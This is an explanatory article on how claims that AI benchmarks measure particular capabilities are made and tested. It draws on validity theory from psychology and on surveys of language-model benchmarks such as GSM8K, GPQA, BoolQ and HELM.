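# Which capabilities does a benchmark cover? How such claims are made, tested and counted

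## What does it mean to say that a benchmark covers a capability?

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a set of tasks together with a rule for scoring a system's answers. Each question or problem in the set is called an item. Companies run benchmarks to compare their systems with those of rivals, researchers run them to find weaknesses, and regulators have begun to rely on them. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measurement to Meaning* that the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk. Nearly all the people who use benchmarks treat the score as evidence of a broader ability, such as reasoning, writing software or helping somebody build a weapon, and have little interest in the items themselves.

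A capability here is what a system can do across many tasks. A coverage claim is the statement that a benchmark, or some of its items, measures a particular capability. Such claims are often only a few words long, such as the name of a benchmark, a heading in a product announcement or a row in a survey. People infer a capability from performance rather than observing it directly, and the inference can be wrong even when every item is sound and the marking is perfect.

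### The parts of a benchmark

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models (the text-producing systems behind chatbots) and divided each into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. The phenomenon is the abstract concept the benchmark is meant to measure, the task is what the system has to do, and the metric is the rule that turns its answers into a number. The paper's example is GSM8K, which researchers at the AI company OpenAI released in 2021. Its phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, its task is to give short answers to school word problems, and its metric is exact match, which gives credit only if the final answer agrees with the stored one.

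*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) presents GSM8K, a benchmark of about 8,500 problems composed by human writers, with roughly 1,000 set aside for testing. Each problem takes between two and eight steps of elementary arithmetic. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the system must work out how many each person gets (six).

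Psychologists have an older word for the phenomenon, "construct", which means the abstract quality that a test's makers want it to measure. Anyone can download the GSM8K problems and rerun the scoring, so there is little to dispute about the task and metric. But "multi-step mathematical reasoning" is an idea about what produces the answers, and the coverage claim connects the answers to that idea.

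### Performance, capability and propensity

A score on GSM8K measures performance, which is the share of the items a particular system got right under particular conditions. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats a capability, by contrast, as a theoretical quantity that nobody can measure the way they would measure a person's height. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) uses the same distinction to separate two styles of testing. Performance-oriented evaluation measures only the result, while capability-oriented evaluation looks for the hidden factors that make some systems do better than others. The second is harder because every item draws on several of those factors at once.

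*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a definition from the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, on which a system has the capability to do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". On this definition, one lucky success isn't enough to show a capability, and a failure may reflect something other than inability, such as a prompt that never got the system to attempt the task properly.

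*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the second point with a child who fails a test of whether she understands that other people can hold mistaken beliefs. She may not understand this, or she may not have followed the wording of the question. Similarly, a language model that can't produce an answer in the required format may still assign a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one.

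Cobbe and colleagues trained a mid-sized model on GSM8K and found that it solved 20.6% of the problems when it wrote out its working before answering. When they trained the same starting model to give the final answer straight away, it solved 5.2% of the same problems. Each figure measures performance under one set of conditions, and inferring the model's capability at mathematical reasoning from either one requires further argument.

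Capability also differs from propensity, which is what a system tends to do. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of counting how often a language model produces harmful answers to medical questions. A low count might come from a model that can't write convincing bad advice or from one that can but usually doesn't, and the count alone doesn't show which. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recommends reporting capability and safety behaviour separately rather than combining them into a single safety score. A coverage claim therefore has to specify whether it concerns capability or propensity. "This benchmark covers deception", for example, could mean that the benchmark measures whether a model can deceive or how often it does.

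### The steps from score to claim

Suppose a system scores 90% on GSM8K and its developer concludes that it can do multi-step mathematical reasoning. For that conclusion to hold, the marking must give a correct score on these items, the score must represent performance on all tasks of the same kind, and performance on those tasks must be good evidence that the system has the capability. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer for people who design tests for humans, describes a similar sequence from the work of the measurement theorist Kane. It runs from an observed performance to a score, then to performance in the test setting generally, then to performance in real life, and finally to a decision, and each step is an assumption that may be false.

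Scoring can also introduce errors, even though it looks safe. In one of the three example problems that Cobbe and colleagues print, Tina buys 36 sodas for a party of six. Three people drink three each, two drink four each and one drinks five, for a total of 22, so 14 are left. The printed solution mistakenly adds another 3 to the total and arrives at 11, so under exact match a system that answers correctly gets no credit. The designers estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems contain serious errors, so this is not a reason to discard the benchmark. Exact match also gives credit to some solutions that reach the right number by flawed reasoning, because it can't detect the flaws.

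A benchmark score doesn't generalize to all tasks of the same kind when the items are a poor sample of those tasks, or when the system has seen the items before. Bean and colleagues cite tests in which performance dropped significantly on new problems similar to GSM8K's. They think the original problems had probably leaked into training data. If so, the original score was accurate for GSM8K's own problems but too high as an estimate of performance on school word problems in general.

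The hardest step to support is the claim that the model has the capability, because many descriptions of what it can do fit the same result. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives an example from law. A model that does well on a legal test may be good at general legal reasoning, or only at answering questions about a supplied text or recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources. These descriptions predict the same results on the test, but different results when a lawyer asks for a memo that depends on finding the current authorities. Adding more items of the same kind may never show which one is right. Similarly, a good score on GSM8K fits both "multi-step mathematical reasoning" and "working through short arithmetic stories".

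Reynolds argues that finding a good study for each link isn't enough to repair the chain, because one study may not end where the next begins. For example, one sound study of "legal reasoning" can test a bare model on supplied texts, while another tests memos that a lawyer has already corrected. To address this, *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) proposes breaking the inference into small steps, writing down the conditions under which each one holds, and looking for evidence on each condition. Broader conclusions need more steps, so the inference can fail in more places.

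### One test, several claims

Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a score, though theorists disagree about what else it involves. It is called construct validity when the interpretation concerns a construct. A test can support one interpretation well and another hardly at all, so "is this benchmark valid?" is a badly formed question unless it specifies the interpretation.

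The same benchmark score gives less support to a claim that is further from what the benchmark tests. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the strongest school-age mathematicians. They think this is reasonably good evidence that the system can solve linear algebra exercises from a textbook, because the techniques overlap. It is much weaker evidence that the system reasons about mathematics like a human expert, because human reasoning, in their view, also includes common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking, and Olympiad problems test little of that.

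They also distinguish three claims about GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The narrowest is that a system can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those sciences. A wider claim is that it can answer questions in specialised science generally, whatever their format. The widest is that it has general reasoning abilities that extend beyond present human specialisms. Showing that GPQA can't establish the widest claim doesn't weaken the narrowest, which may be all that a given user needs.

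### Two ways for a test to miss its construct

Most complaints about coverage concern two faults that the psychologist Samuel Messick described in tests of people in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). Construct underrepresentation means that the test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means that the test is too broad, so scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct.

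Bean and colleagues give an example of narrow coverage. Some benchmarks reuse problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition that students take without a calculator. Its problem writers therefore choose numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable by hand. Each problem is sound, but as a test of general mathematical ability, the reused problems leave out calculation with large numbers.

An example of the broad kind is a benchmark of common-sense questions that accepts answers only in a strict data format. A system that knows the answer but misplaces a bracket scores zero. Messick calls this irrelevant difficulty. The opposite problem is irrelevant easiness, where a clue in the wording or familiarity with the material lets someone answer correctly without the skill. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a modern example from tests of how well people work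 with AI, where a candidate can copy the AI's answer.

Messick held that both faults are present in every assessment, and that what counts as irrelevant is often contentious. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas is a contaminant if the construct is mathematical knowledge, but it is part of what the test should measure if the construct is the broader "mathematical power" that American mathematics teachers wrote into their standards. GSM8K has the same problem. Cobbe and colleagues write that its main difficulty lies both in interpreting the question and in reasoning through the steps. A system that misreads a problem has failed at the construct if the label is "solving word problems", but if the label is "mathematical reasoning", one could argue that reading skill is a contaminant.

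### Who attaches the label

Coverage claims come from at least three kinds of people, who have different information. One is the designer, who names the benchmark and describes its purpose. Even the designer's wording can vary. Cobbe and colleagues write of "multi-step mathematical reasoning" but also recommend GSM8K for probing "informal reasoning ability", which sounds much broader.

The developer of an AI system then reports a score under a heading. Salaudeen and colleagues reproduce a results table in which GPQA scores appear under the heading of graduate-level reasoning. GPQA's full name refers only to graduate-level questions and answers that resist a web search; the developer added the word "reasoning". This can happen without bad faith, because a table needs short headings and "accuracy on multiple-choice questions in three sciences" is too long.

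The third party is the reviewer, who sorts many benchmarks into a table by capability. Bean and colleagues, with a team of 29 expert reviewers, placed 18.5% of their benchmarks under reasoning, 8.1% under alignment (roughly, whether a system behaves as people intend) and 5.7% under code generation. Reviewers depend heavily on what the designers wrote down, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) warns that benchmark documentation can leave the construct implicit, in which case the reviewer has to supply one. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) adds that a label is meaningful only to the extent that the task and procedure measure what it names, and that constructs researchers validated on humans may not apply to AI systems at all. These cautions apply to all three parties.

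### Target capabilities and looser links

A benchmark item requires more than the capability named in the benchmark's label. Its target capability is the one its designers built it and score it to measure. A supporting capability is one that the item also requires but was not built to measure. To solve the problem about Beth's cookies, a system has to read English, know that a dozen is twelve, and multiply and divide correctly. The models of 2021 often made arithmetic mistakes, so Cobbe and colleagues gave theirs a calculator, which made the score depend less on that supporting capability.

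Whether someone could therefore list GSM8K as a test of reading depends on how loose a link between item and capability they accept. Four hypothetical items can illustrate this for the ability to find security flaws in software. The first targets that ability by giving the system a web server's code and awarding credit for locating the flaw that would let an attacker read private files.

Another item asks the system to repair the login page of an online shop, which lets strangers in if they type a certain string of characters. Automatic tests check that the repaired page works. The system would normally have to find the flaw before fixing it, but it is scored only on the repair. This link is incidental, meaning that the item exercises the capability on the way to the answer. The item might not exercise it at all, because a system could replace the whole page with a standard one without noticing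 the flaw.

A third item is a hard logic puzzle that involves no software. An analyst might still read high scores on such puzzles as a sign that a system would be good at finding flaws, perhaps because earlier systems that did well at one also did well at the other. The puzzle does not exercise that capability, so the score serves only as a predictor, though it can be a good one. Salaudeen and colleagues allow that Olympiad scores might reliably predict scores in college linear algebra even if nobody can agree on what construct connects them.

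The fourth item is a question about the year a famous computer worm spread. It has a topical link to finding flaws because it mentions the subject, and a keyword search would pick it out, but answering it only requires remembering a date.

Anywhere from one to four items cover the skill of finding security flaws, depending on which links count as coverage. People disagree about which links should count.

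## What would make such a claim true?

Even when designers build a test for one capability and score it for nothing else, the label can still be wrong. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about what makes a label correct. Some look for a pattern of relations between the test and other measurements. Others examine the argument that leads from a score to a conclusion. A third group holds that a test measures a quality only if the quality exists and causes the differences in scores.

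The claim that a sequence-completion test measures reasoning in a language model illustrates the disagreement. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) gives a typical item, in which the system has to supply the next number in the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. From the third number on, each is the sum of the two before it, so the answer is 21. But this is the well-known Fibonacci sequence, and a model whose training data included it many times could recall the 21 without any reasoning.

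### Cronbach and Meehl's network

Cronbach and Meehl wrote *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) after serving on an American Psychological Association committee that was trying to specify what test-makers should investigate before they publish. Testers could already compare scores with an outside criterion, such as a psychiatrist's diagnosis, or show that the items were a fair sample of some defined body of material. Neither method works for qualities like proneness to anxiety or reasoning, because no single criterion captures such a quality and nobody can list everything that belongs to it.

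Their alternative starts from the view that making clear what something is, scientifically, means stating the laws in which it occurs. They called the interlocking set of laws a nomological network, from the Greek word for law. A law may connect two observable things, a construct and an observable thing, or two constructs, and it may hold only as a statistical tendency. At least some of the laws must involve observations, because otherwise no result could count against the theory.

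They illustrate this with an imaginary test and a handful of correlations. (A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely two measurements rise and fall together.) Suppose the test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That fits a test of anxiety, but it also fits a test of academic ambition. In further studies, the test correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt a person's thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It has almost no correlation with social class, career aims or values. A test of ambition should have correlated with those last three, so ambition is ruled out as an explanation. The anxiety interpretation survives as long as the current theory of anxiety can account for the correlations that were found and doesn't predict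 any that were not.

This reasoning yields a degree of validity, sometimes as a rough number. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a supposed creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory puzzle that seems to require creativity, then creativity would account for at least 0.60², or 36%, of that variation and at most 84%. Cronbach and Meehl call the lower bound tentative because the test and the puzzle might share something irrelevant to creativity.

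To apply this method to the sequence test, a tester would first write down what should correlate with reasoning, such as success at logical syllogisms. The tester would then give all the tests to many language models, which take the place of the people in a psychologist's sample, and check whether the scores correlate where the network requires it and not elsewhere. If models were passing the sequence test by recall, their scores on famous sequences should correlate little with their scores on newly written syllogisms.

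Cronbach and Meehl acknowledge that the same evidence can convince one psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness and convince another that it doesn't, if the first includes repressed hostility in "aggressiveness" and the second means overt assault. Public validation therefore needs a network that the test's users share. Similarly, someone who thinks reasoning must include noticing when a question has no good answer could reject the sequence test as a measure of reasoning without disputing any of the correlations.

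### The argument from a score to its use

Messick (1987), in *Validity*, argued that there is only one type of validity, construct validity, and that it requires many lines of evidence. Messick developed this view further in 1989 and restated it in the 1995 article that describes underrepresentation and irrelevant variance. Cronbach and Meehl had already treated validity as a property of inferences rather than of tests. Messick extended it to the actions people take because of a score, and made the social consequences of testing and the values that a label implies part of judging validity.

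Messick distinguishes six aspects of that judgment: the content of the items, the mental processes people use on them, how the scoring combines the answers, how far results generalize, how scores relate to other measures, and the consequences of testing. Harmful consequences make a test invalid only when they come from a fault in the test, such as difficulty irrelevant to what it is meant to measure.

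Kane, whose chain from performance to decision appeared above, turned this into a procedure of writing out the claims that an interpretation depends on and then evaluating each one. In one example, a college uses a test to place students in either remedial algebra or calculus, and Kane lists seven assumptions behind the practice. Messick, discussing this example, points out that even this careful list omits an important assumption, that a total score is a suitable basis for placement. A total score lets strength in some algebra skills make up for weakness in others, and a profile of separate skills might place students better.

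To apply this to the sequence test, we need to know what the score will be used for. Freiesleben mentions using reasoning scores to choose a language model for filling in tax forms. A company that did this would need evidence that the marking is right, that the items represent sequence problems in general, and that models with higher scores make fewer mistakes on tax forms. It would also want to know how the models get their answers. Messick suggests asking people to think aloud or timing the parts of a task. The closest equivalent to thinking aloud is a model's written working, though the model may not have reached its answer that way. A tester would probably learn more by changing the starting numbers so that no memorised series fits.

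The company has much less to prove if it claims only that sequence scores predict accuracy on tax forms. It can check that prediction directly, whether or not the sequences test "reasoning". If it wants to use the same score for contracts or medical records, where it has no such check, it has to assume that the sequences test a general reasoning ability that those tasks also require.

### A cause inside the system

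Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, thought that all this had made a simple idea complicated. For a test to be valid, they required only that the attribute exist and that variations in it cause variations in the test's results. They concluded that validation research should study how the attribute affects scores, rather than its relations to other attributes, as in the network account. *Validity and Truth*, by the same three psychologists, states that a test is valid for an attribute if and only if it is true that its scores measure that attribute.

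On this view, whether a test is valid is a separate question from whether anybody has good reason to think so. Heat made the mercury in thermometers expand long before physicists could explain why, so on the causal account thermometers measured temperature all along. Cronbach and Meehl also use the thermometer as an example, but they focus on how it came to be accepted. It roughly agreed with what people felt, different observers got the same readings, it made other regularities neater, and eventually the kinetic theory of heat explained the connection between heat and the mercury's expansion.

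If the sequence test measures reasoning in this sense, then the model has a mechanism for reasoning, and changing that mechanism would change the score. To show this, researchers would have to find the mechanism and interfere with it. Scores on unfamiliar sequences should then fall, but the model should still be able to recite the Fibonacci numbers. A strong correlation with syllogism scores wouldn't be enough to prove the claim, because something other than reasoning could affect both scores.

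In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that a hidden variable can cause differences between people without describing a process in any one person. To draw conclusions about individuals, researchers have to model what happens within them. Similarly, if a statistician analyses the scores of a hundred language models and extracts a "reasoning factor" that explains why some do better than others, it doesn't follow that any one of the models contains a corresponding mechanism.

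### Freiesleben's case for the network

Freiesleben argues that researchers who study language models should adopt the network account, at least for now. The first premise is that people who hear that a model can reason understand this much as they would if it were said of a person, and expect the model to have related abilities. Researchers who use the word therefore owe an explanation of what it means for a model. The other premises are that the causal account assumes too much about models to supply this explanation, and that the inferential account offers too little about the construct itself.

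Freiesleben's objection to the causal account is that it's unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning, rather than just behave in ways that resemble human reasoning. Those who think the model has this attribute have to provide strong evidence for it.

Researchers might look for causal evidence in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a model's internal components produce its behaviour. Freiesleben replies that the results so far concern narrow things, such as facts about Paris, the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge, or addition. Nobody has shown a robust correspondence between internal structures and anything as complex as reasoning. This is a fair reply, but it depends on the current state of the research, so the premise gets weaker as the field advances. It also leaves room for causal claims about narrower capabilities. The Fibonacci item requires adding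 8 and 13, and if researchers can find the mechanism that does the adding, they have a decent causal case that the item measures addition, though not that it measures "reasoning".

A stricter defender of the causal account could accept that models have no such attributes and conclude that people should stop talking about measuring models' capabilities. Freiesleben finds this too restrictive, because capability language helps people describe and predict what models do. The language does seem useful in this way, but that doesn't quite answer the objection, since a word can help people make predictions even when nothing has been measured.

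A more relaxed defender could say that a capability is just the behaviour, but one kind of behaviour doesn't generally cause another. For example, a model's success at judging what people believe may correlate with its success at reasoning problems without causing it. Without causes, only statistical dependencies remain, which is roughly what the network account describes.

The complaint against the inferential account is that a company could build a careful argument from sequence scores to tax forms without ever saying what reasoning is. Freiesleben adds that it is hard to tell where validity is established now that it includes everything from marking to ethics. Kane, as Freiesleben reports, accepted that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a network behind them. This is probably the strongest premise of the case, but it shows only that the inferential account needs a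 network, not that a network makes the rest of the argument unnecessary. Freiesleben more or less agrees, citing proposals to treat the three accounts as complementary. The conclusion is therefore mostly about what to do first, and Freiesleben expects the inferential tradition to matter more once the legal and ethical implications of scores become the main concern.

### Can relations pin down a meaning?

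Borsboom and colleagues, quoted by Freiesleben, objected to the network account itself, arguing that few psychological terms, if any, can be unambiguously identified by their relations to others. Borsboom's doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, explains why. Physics has well-specified theories, but psychology has vague connections between loosely defined notions, which Borsboom calls "nomological sketchwork". These connections are consistent with too many interpretations to fix the meaning of any term.

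Cronbach and Meehl had already conceded much of this. They wrote that nobody would know precisely what anxiety is until they knew all the laws involving it, and that even an incomplete network gives a construct whatever meaning it has. But they expected psychologists to keep filling in the network. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have carried out the tests Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

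Freiesleben replies first that researchers can already characterise terms by their relations, using patterns of word use across large collections of text. This is of limited help, because those patterns concern how people use the word "reasoning", while the dispute is over whether a set of scores measures one quality rather than another. The better reply is that psychologists have thin networks partly for practical reasons. They can't easily give the same people dozens of tests, whereas anyone with access to a language model can run as many benchmarks on it as they like. The resulting table of correlations would be much richer, but it might still fit more than one explanation, since scores on tests of quite different abilities can correlate merely because the tests all use long instructions.

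Psychologists have not settled the matter either. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* recommends replacing nomological networks with pragmatic theories that researchers judge by how well they explain things.

Borsboom and colleagues also insist that even large correlations are not enough. Freiesleben answers that causal structures, if they exist, will produce systematic correlations, so agreement with the network is at least a necessary condition. If no such structures exist, agreement still gives partial justification for describing models in the vocabulary of human psychology. Calling agreement necessary is a bit too strong. Cronbach and Meehl mention an exception in which two tests of one construct barely correlate because a second attribute helps people on one test and hurts them on the other. And if every model gets nearly every item right, there is hardly any variation to correlate.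 A missing correlation is therefore a reason to investigate, but doesn't by itself refute the label.

### Borrowing the human network

Someone still has to supply the network, and Freiesleben proposes starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used account of human mental abilities. The theory arranges these abilities in three levels, with narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning and working memory in the middle, and a single general factor at the top.

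Under the proposal, a researcher would build a benchmark for each narrow task that belongs to reasoning, including sequences, syllogisms and multistep planning. Each benchmark would need representative items, and its scores should agree with those from an independently built benchmark for the same task. The researcher would then take a weighted average of the task scores as the reasoning score and check it against the rest of the network. In Freiesleben's simplified example, the reasoning score should correlate positively with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence.

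Freiesleben calls applying a theory about people to models "a non-trivial assumption" and allows that the right network for models may turn out to be different. The case for borrowing the human theory is that it is mature and well supported, and that it keeps the technical meaning of "reasoning" close to what ordinary listeners will take it to mean. The second reason is a good one, and it doesn't depend on models having minds like ours. It treats the human network as a list of expectations that might be false of a model. For example, if people who hear "reasoning" also expect a decent working memory, somebody should check whether the model has one.

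But the results are harder to interpret than they would be for people. The thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* reports that applying the statistical models of human abilities to benchmark scores produces a dominant factor that appears to be a proxy for the language model's size. Human populations have nothing comparable. Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so sequence scores and working-memory scores could rise together across a set of models even if the two abilities had no particular connection. A researcher could mistake this for support for the human theory.

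Size could also mislead in the other direction. If larger models also did better on tests of emotional intelligence, scores on those tests and on the reasoning benchmark would not be independent as expected, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the benchmark was contaminated. Comparing models of similar size would help. The thesis instead includes size in the statistical model as an influence on capabilities, which in turn influence scores.

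### When abilities come apart

The check can fail. Freiesleben, for example, cites studies suggesting that some language models score extremely high on reasoning and very low on working memory, contrary to what the human theory predicts. Cronbach and Meehl list three possible explanations for a failed prediction: the test doesn't measure the construct, the network is wrong, or the experiment was badly designed. The result alone doesn't show which is correct, because a prediction rests on several assumptions and any of them may be at fault. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

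Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. For working memory, there is a more specific reason to suspect it. In a common test, people hear a string of digits and repeat it backwards without writing anything down. A language model has the digits in its input the whole time, so the same items may test something different in a model, and its score, whether high or low, may not mean what it would for a person.

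But we shouldn't presume for long that the human theory is right about language models. Cronbach and Meehl advise that whether to modify a theory depends on how well earlier data confirm it. The data that confirmed the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory so well came from people, so there is less reason to trust it as a theory of language models. Checking the benchmark first makes sense mainly because it's relatively easy. If several independently built tests of working memory agreed with one another, and the gap persisted among models of similar size, the network would need to change.

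On the network account, changing the network means changing the concept. Cronbach and Meehl consider this legitimate. They imagine a tester who finds that vocabulary, arithmetic, general-information and similarities tests all correlate, and decides that intelligence is skill with words. Then a puzzle with coloured blocks, explained entirely in mime, turns out to depend strongly on the same factor, and the tester has to revise that definition. A researcher may also split a concept in two, for instance by distinguishing types of anxiety. Either kind of change needs to be tested on fresh data, because the new version may only fit the peculiarities of the old data. For language models, the obvious split would be between reasoning as people have it, which is linked to working memory, and a narrower ability to find rules in short problems. A developer who kept labelling scores for the narrower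 ability "reasoning" would encourage readers to infer, wrongly, that they measure the human kind.

A defender of the causal account would describe the same discovery differently. If models solve the sequences by the same process as people, the concept stays the same, and the discovery shows that reasoning can operate without much working memory. If models use a different process, the test was measuring something else in them from the start. The network account can't settle which case is true, because correlations aren't enough to distinguish them. Progress in interpretability would make the most difference on this question.

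Someone working from Messick and Kane could keep the word and reject only the inference that a model with a high sequence score will keep track of the figures in a long tax return. Cronbach and Meehl recommend similar caution when tests are used in practice. They say that a test's publisher should report a negative finding as a stop sign, and that nobody should base final decisions on the test until researchers reconcile it with the construct. The company with the tax forms can follow this advice immediately by testing its candidate models on long tax returns.

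## How do designers decide what their benchmark measures, and how well do they justify it?

Few designers of AI benchmarks set out to follow a theory of validity, but they still make the choices that such theories are about. They pick a concept, decide what belongs to it, find or write items, choose a scoring rule and tell readers what the scores mean. If they don't explain these choices, others have to guess them from the finished test.

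*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) arranges the choices in four levels, adapted from the political scientists Adcock and Collier. The background concept is everything people mean by a word such as "reasoning", including conflicting meanings. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, detailed enough to connect the word to observable things. The instrument is what designers use to observe those things, such as scoring rules and instructions for human raters. The measurements are the resulting numbers.

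Their main example is measuring how much a chatbot's output demeans social groups. A designer first selects the groups, say women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. Because "demeaning" is too vague to count, the designer uses research in linguistics and psychology to list specific patterns, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. Each pattern becomes an indicator, a variable whose value is the number of times the pattern occurs in an output, and the amount of demeaning text is the sum of the indicators. The designer defines all of this before deciding whether linguists, members of the groups or paid crowdworkers will do the counting, and before writing guidelines for them.

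Defining a concept separately from the test lets more people argue about the definition. Somebody with a disability might point out that the list omits calling disabled people "inspirational", without knowing how the software works. Wallach and colleagues think that AI researchers usually skip the definition and go straight from naming a concept to testing for it. In mathematics, for instance, the MATH paper refers to "problem-solving abilities", while the FrontierMath paper discusses AI's potential contributions to mathematical research. People cite both benchmarks as tests of mathematical reasoning, though neither description fully defines it.

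### One set of questions, three benchmarks

*ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) offers a more detailed procedure. It adapts evidence-centred design, a method from educational testing that treats a test as a way of gathering evidence about what a student can do. The designer starts from the benchmark's intended use, then makes choices in five modules: the capabilities to measure, the pool of items that could elicit evidence about them, the way each system receives the items, the selection of items from the pool, and the rules that turn responses into scores. The designer must describe each choice, justify it and support the justification with evidence.

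They tried this on BoolQ (2019), a collection of yes/no questions from real users, and on two benchmarks that include it. One is SuperGLUE, whose eight datasets together are meant to test "general-purpose language understanding". The other is HELM, which began with 15 datasets.

SuperGLUE describes one of its datasets as a test of causal reasoning, but doesn't define causal reasoning or explain how it contributes to understanding language. HELM is more explicit, and connects its overall aim, "practical utility", to seven qualities such as accuracy and calibration.

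The larger problem is in the second module. HELM's designers use the BoolQ questions to measure several things, including social bias. Nobody wrote the questions to elicit evidence of bias, and Liu and colleagues found no argument that they do. One of HELM's bias measures counts words associated with demographic groups, such as the surnames Gomez and Martinez, and compares the counts with an equal split between groups. But a model is supposed to answer BoolQ questions with only "yes" or "no", so its answers should contain no such words to count.

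Designers document the later modules less thoroughly. BoolQ's designers don't say how to prompt or train the systems under test, so two laboratories could get different scores for reasons unrelated to the capability. HELM's designers specify the prompt, which includes five worked examples, and use at most 1,000 items from each dataset, but they don't say how they choose the items. When designers justify their scoring rules at all, they mostly say that the rules are standard. Liu and colleagues read only the paper that introduced each benchmark, so they may have missed justifications published elsewhere, though someone deciding whether to trust the label would probably start with the same papers.

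### A review of 445 benchmarks

Three benchmarks are too few to show how common these gaps are, but Bean and colleagues reviewed many more. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, mostly from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model cut them to 522 by screening titles and abstracts. Then 29 reviewers read those papers and accepted 445. For each accepted paper, a reviewer answered a fixed set of questions about the phenomenon, task, metric and claims.

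Two people independently reviewed 46 papers to check whether the answers depended on who was reading. Their agreement across 30 questions averaged 0.524, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what guessing would produce. (For a question with *k* possible answers, the formula is (*P* − 1/*k*)/(1 − 1/*k*), where *P* is the share of papers on which the readers agreed.) This is moderate agreement, but it varied widely between questions. Readers nearly always agreed on whether a task looked like a plausible test of its phenomenon, but agreed much less about definitions and sampling, which matter most for coverage.

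Most of the papers (78.2%) define what they measure, but the two readers agreed on whether a paper did so only 53.7% of the time, an agreement score of 0.073. Two people who each said "yes" to a random 78% of papers would agree more often, about 66% of the time. The disagreement suggests that many papers contain something that one careful reader accepts as a definition and another doesn't. It also makes the exact percentage unreliable.

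Reviewers judged that 47.8% of the definitions they found concern a contested phenomenon, meaning one with many possible definitions or no clear one, such as "harmlessness". Excluding these and the benchmarks with no definition leaves only about 41% of the benchmarks with a widely agreed definition.

### Boundaries and parts

A definition also has to specify what the concept excludes. Salaudeen and colleagues ask whether solving Olympiad problems captures all the components of reasoning and nothing else. Reviewers recorded 253 benchmarks as covering a subset of the phenomenon as defined, and 196 as claiming to cover all of it.

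Testing a subset is fine if the designers say so, and they mostly seem to. In 435 cases the reviewers found that the claims in a paper's results fit the scope of its definition, and in only 18 did they find otherwise. A benchmark's reputation may often become inflated later, as when a developer listed GPQA scores under "reasoning". It could also be inflated from the start if the definition itself is too generous.

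Bean and colleagues classed 61.2% of the phenomena as composites with several parts. Their example is the capacity to act as an agent, which one benchmark's designers divide into alignment, recognising what the user intends and producing structured output. Finding a route across a two-dimensional map, by contrast, is a single ability. For composites, the reviewers recommend measuring each part separately, which avoids the weakness Messick pointed out in total scores. The codebook records 261 benchmarks that already measure the parts separately and 46 that don't.

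### Choosing the items

After defining what a benchmark measures, a designer still has to decide which tasks fall under the definition. Wallach and colleagues call this specifying the population, and it depends on the purpose of the measurement. Outputs from typical use show how often ordinary users will see demeaning text, while outputs from people deliberately provoking the system are more useful for finding weaknesses that engineers can fix. The resulting scores measure different things, even though both use the same definition of "demeaning".

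A benchmark's items are a sample from a larger population, and Bean and colleagues distinguish four ways of choosing that sample. Suppose the population is questions that people ask a tax helpline. In convenience sampling, the designer uses whatever is available, such as an old accountancy exam. In criterion sampling, the designer takes every question in the helpline's records that satisfies fixed rules, such as having a single correct answer. In targeted sampling, the designer maps out the kinds of tax question and deliberately chooses items for each. In random sampling, the designer draws questions from the records by lot.

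Random sampling gives the best estimate of how a system would do on the helpline's usual questions, but it may miss a rare kind of question, such as one about inheriting a farm. Targeted sampling can guarantee that such questions appear, which helps if the claim is that the test covers tax advice as a whole, but then the average score no longer reflects how often people ask them. The accountancy exam might be good by luck, or because its questions were sampled carefully, though for purposes that concerned accountants.

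Many designers combine methods, so the middle column of this table adds to more than 100%.

| Sampling method | Benchmarks using it at all | Benchmarks using only this |
|---|---|---|
| Convenience | 27.0% or 39.3% | 12.3% |
| Criterion | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Targeted | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Random | 17.1% | 7.0% |

The convenience row has two figures because Bean and colleagues report the use of convenience sampling in two ways. In their results, 12.3% of benchmarks use it exclusively and "another 27.0%" use it in part, for a total of 39.3%. In their recommendations, they give 27.0% as the share that use it at all.

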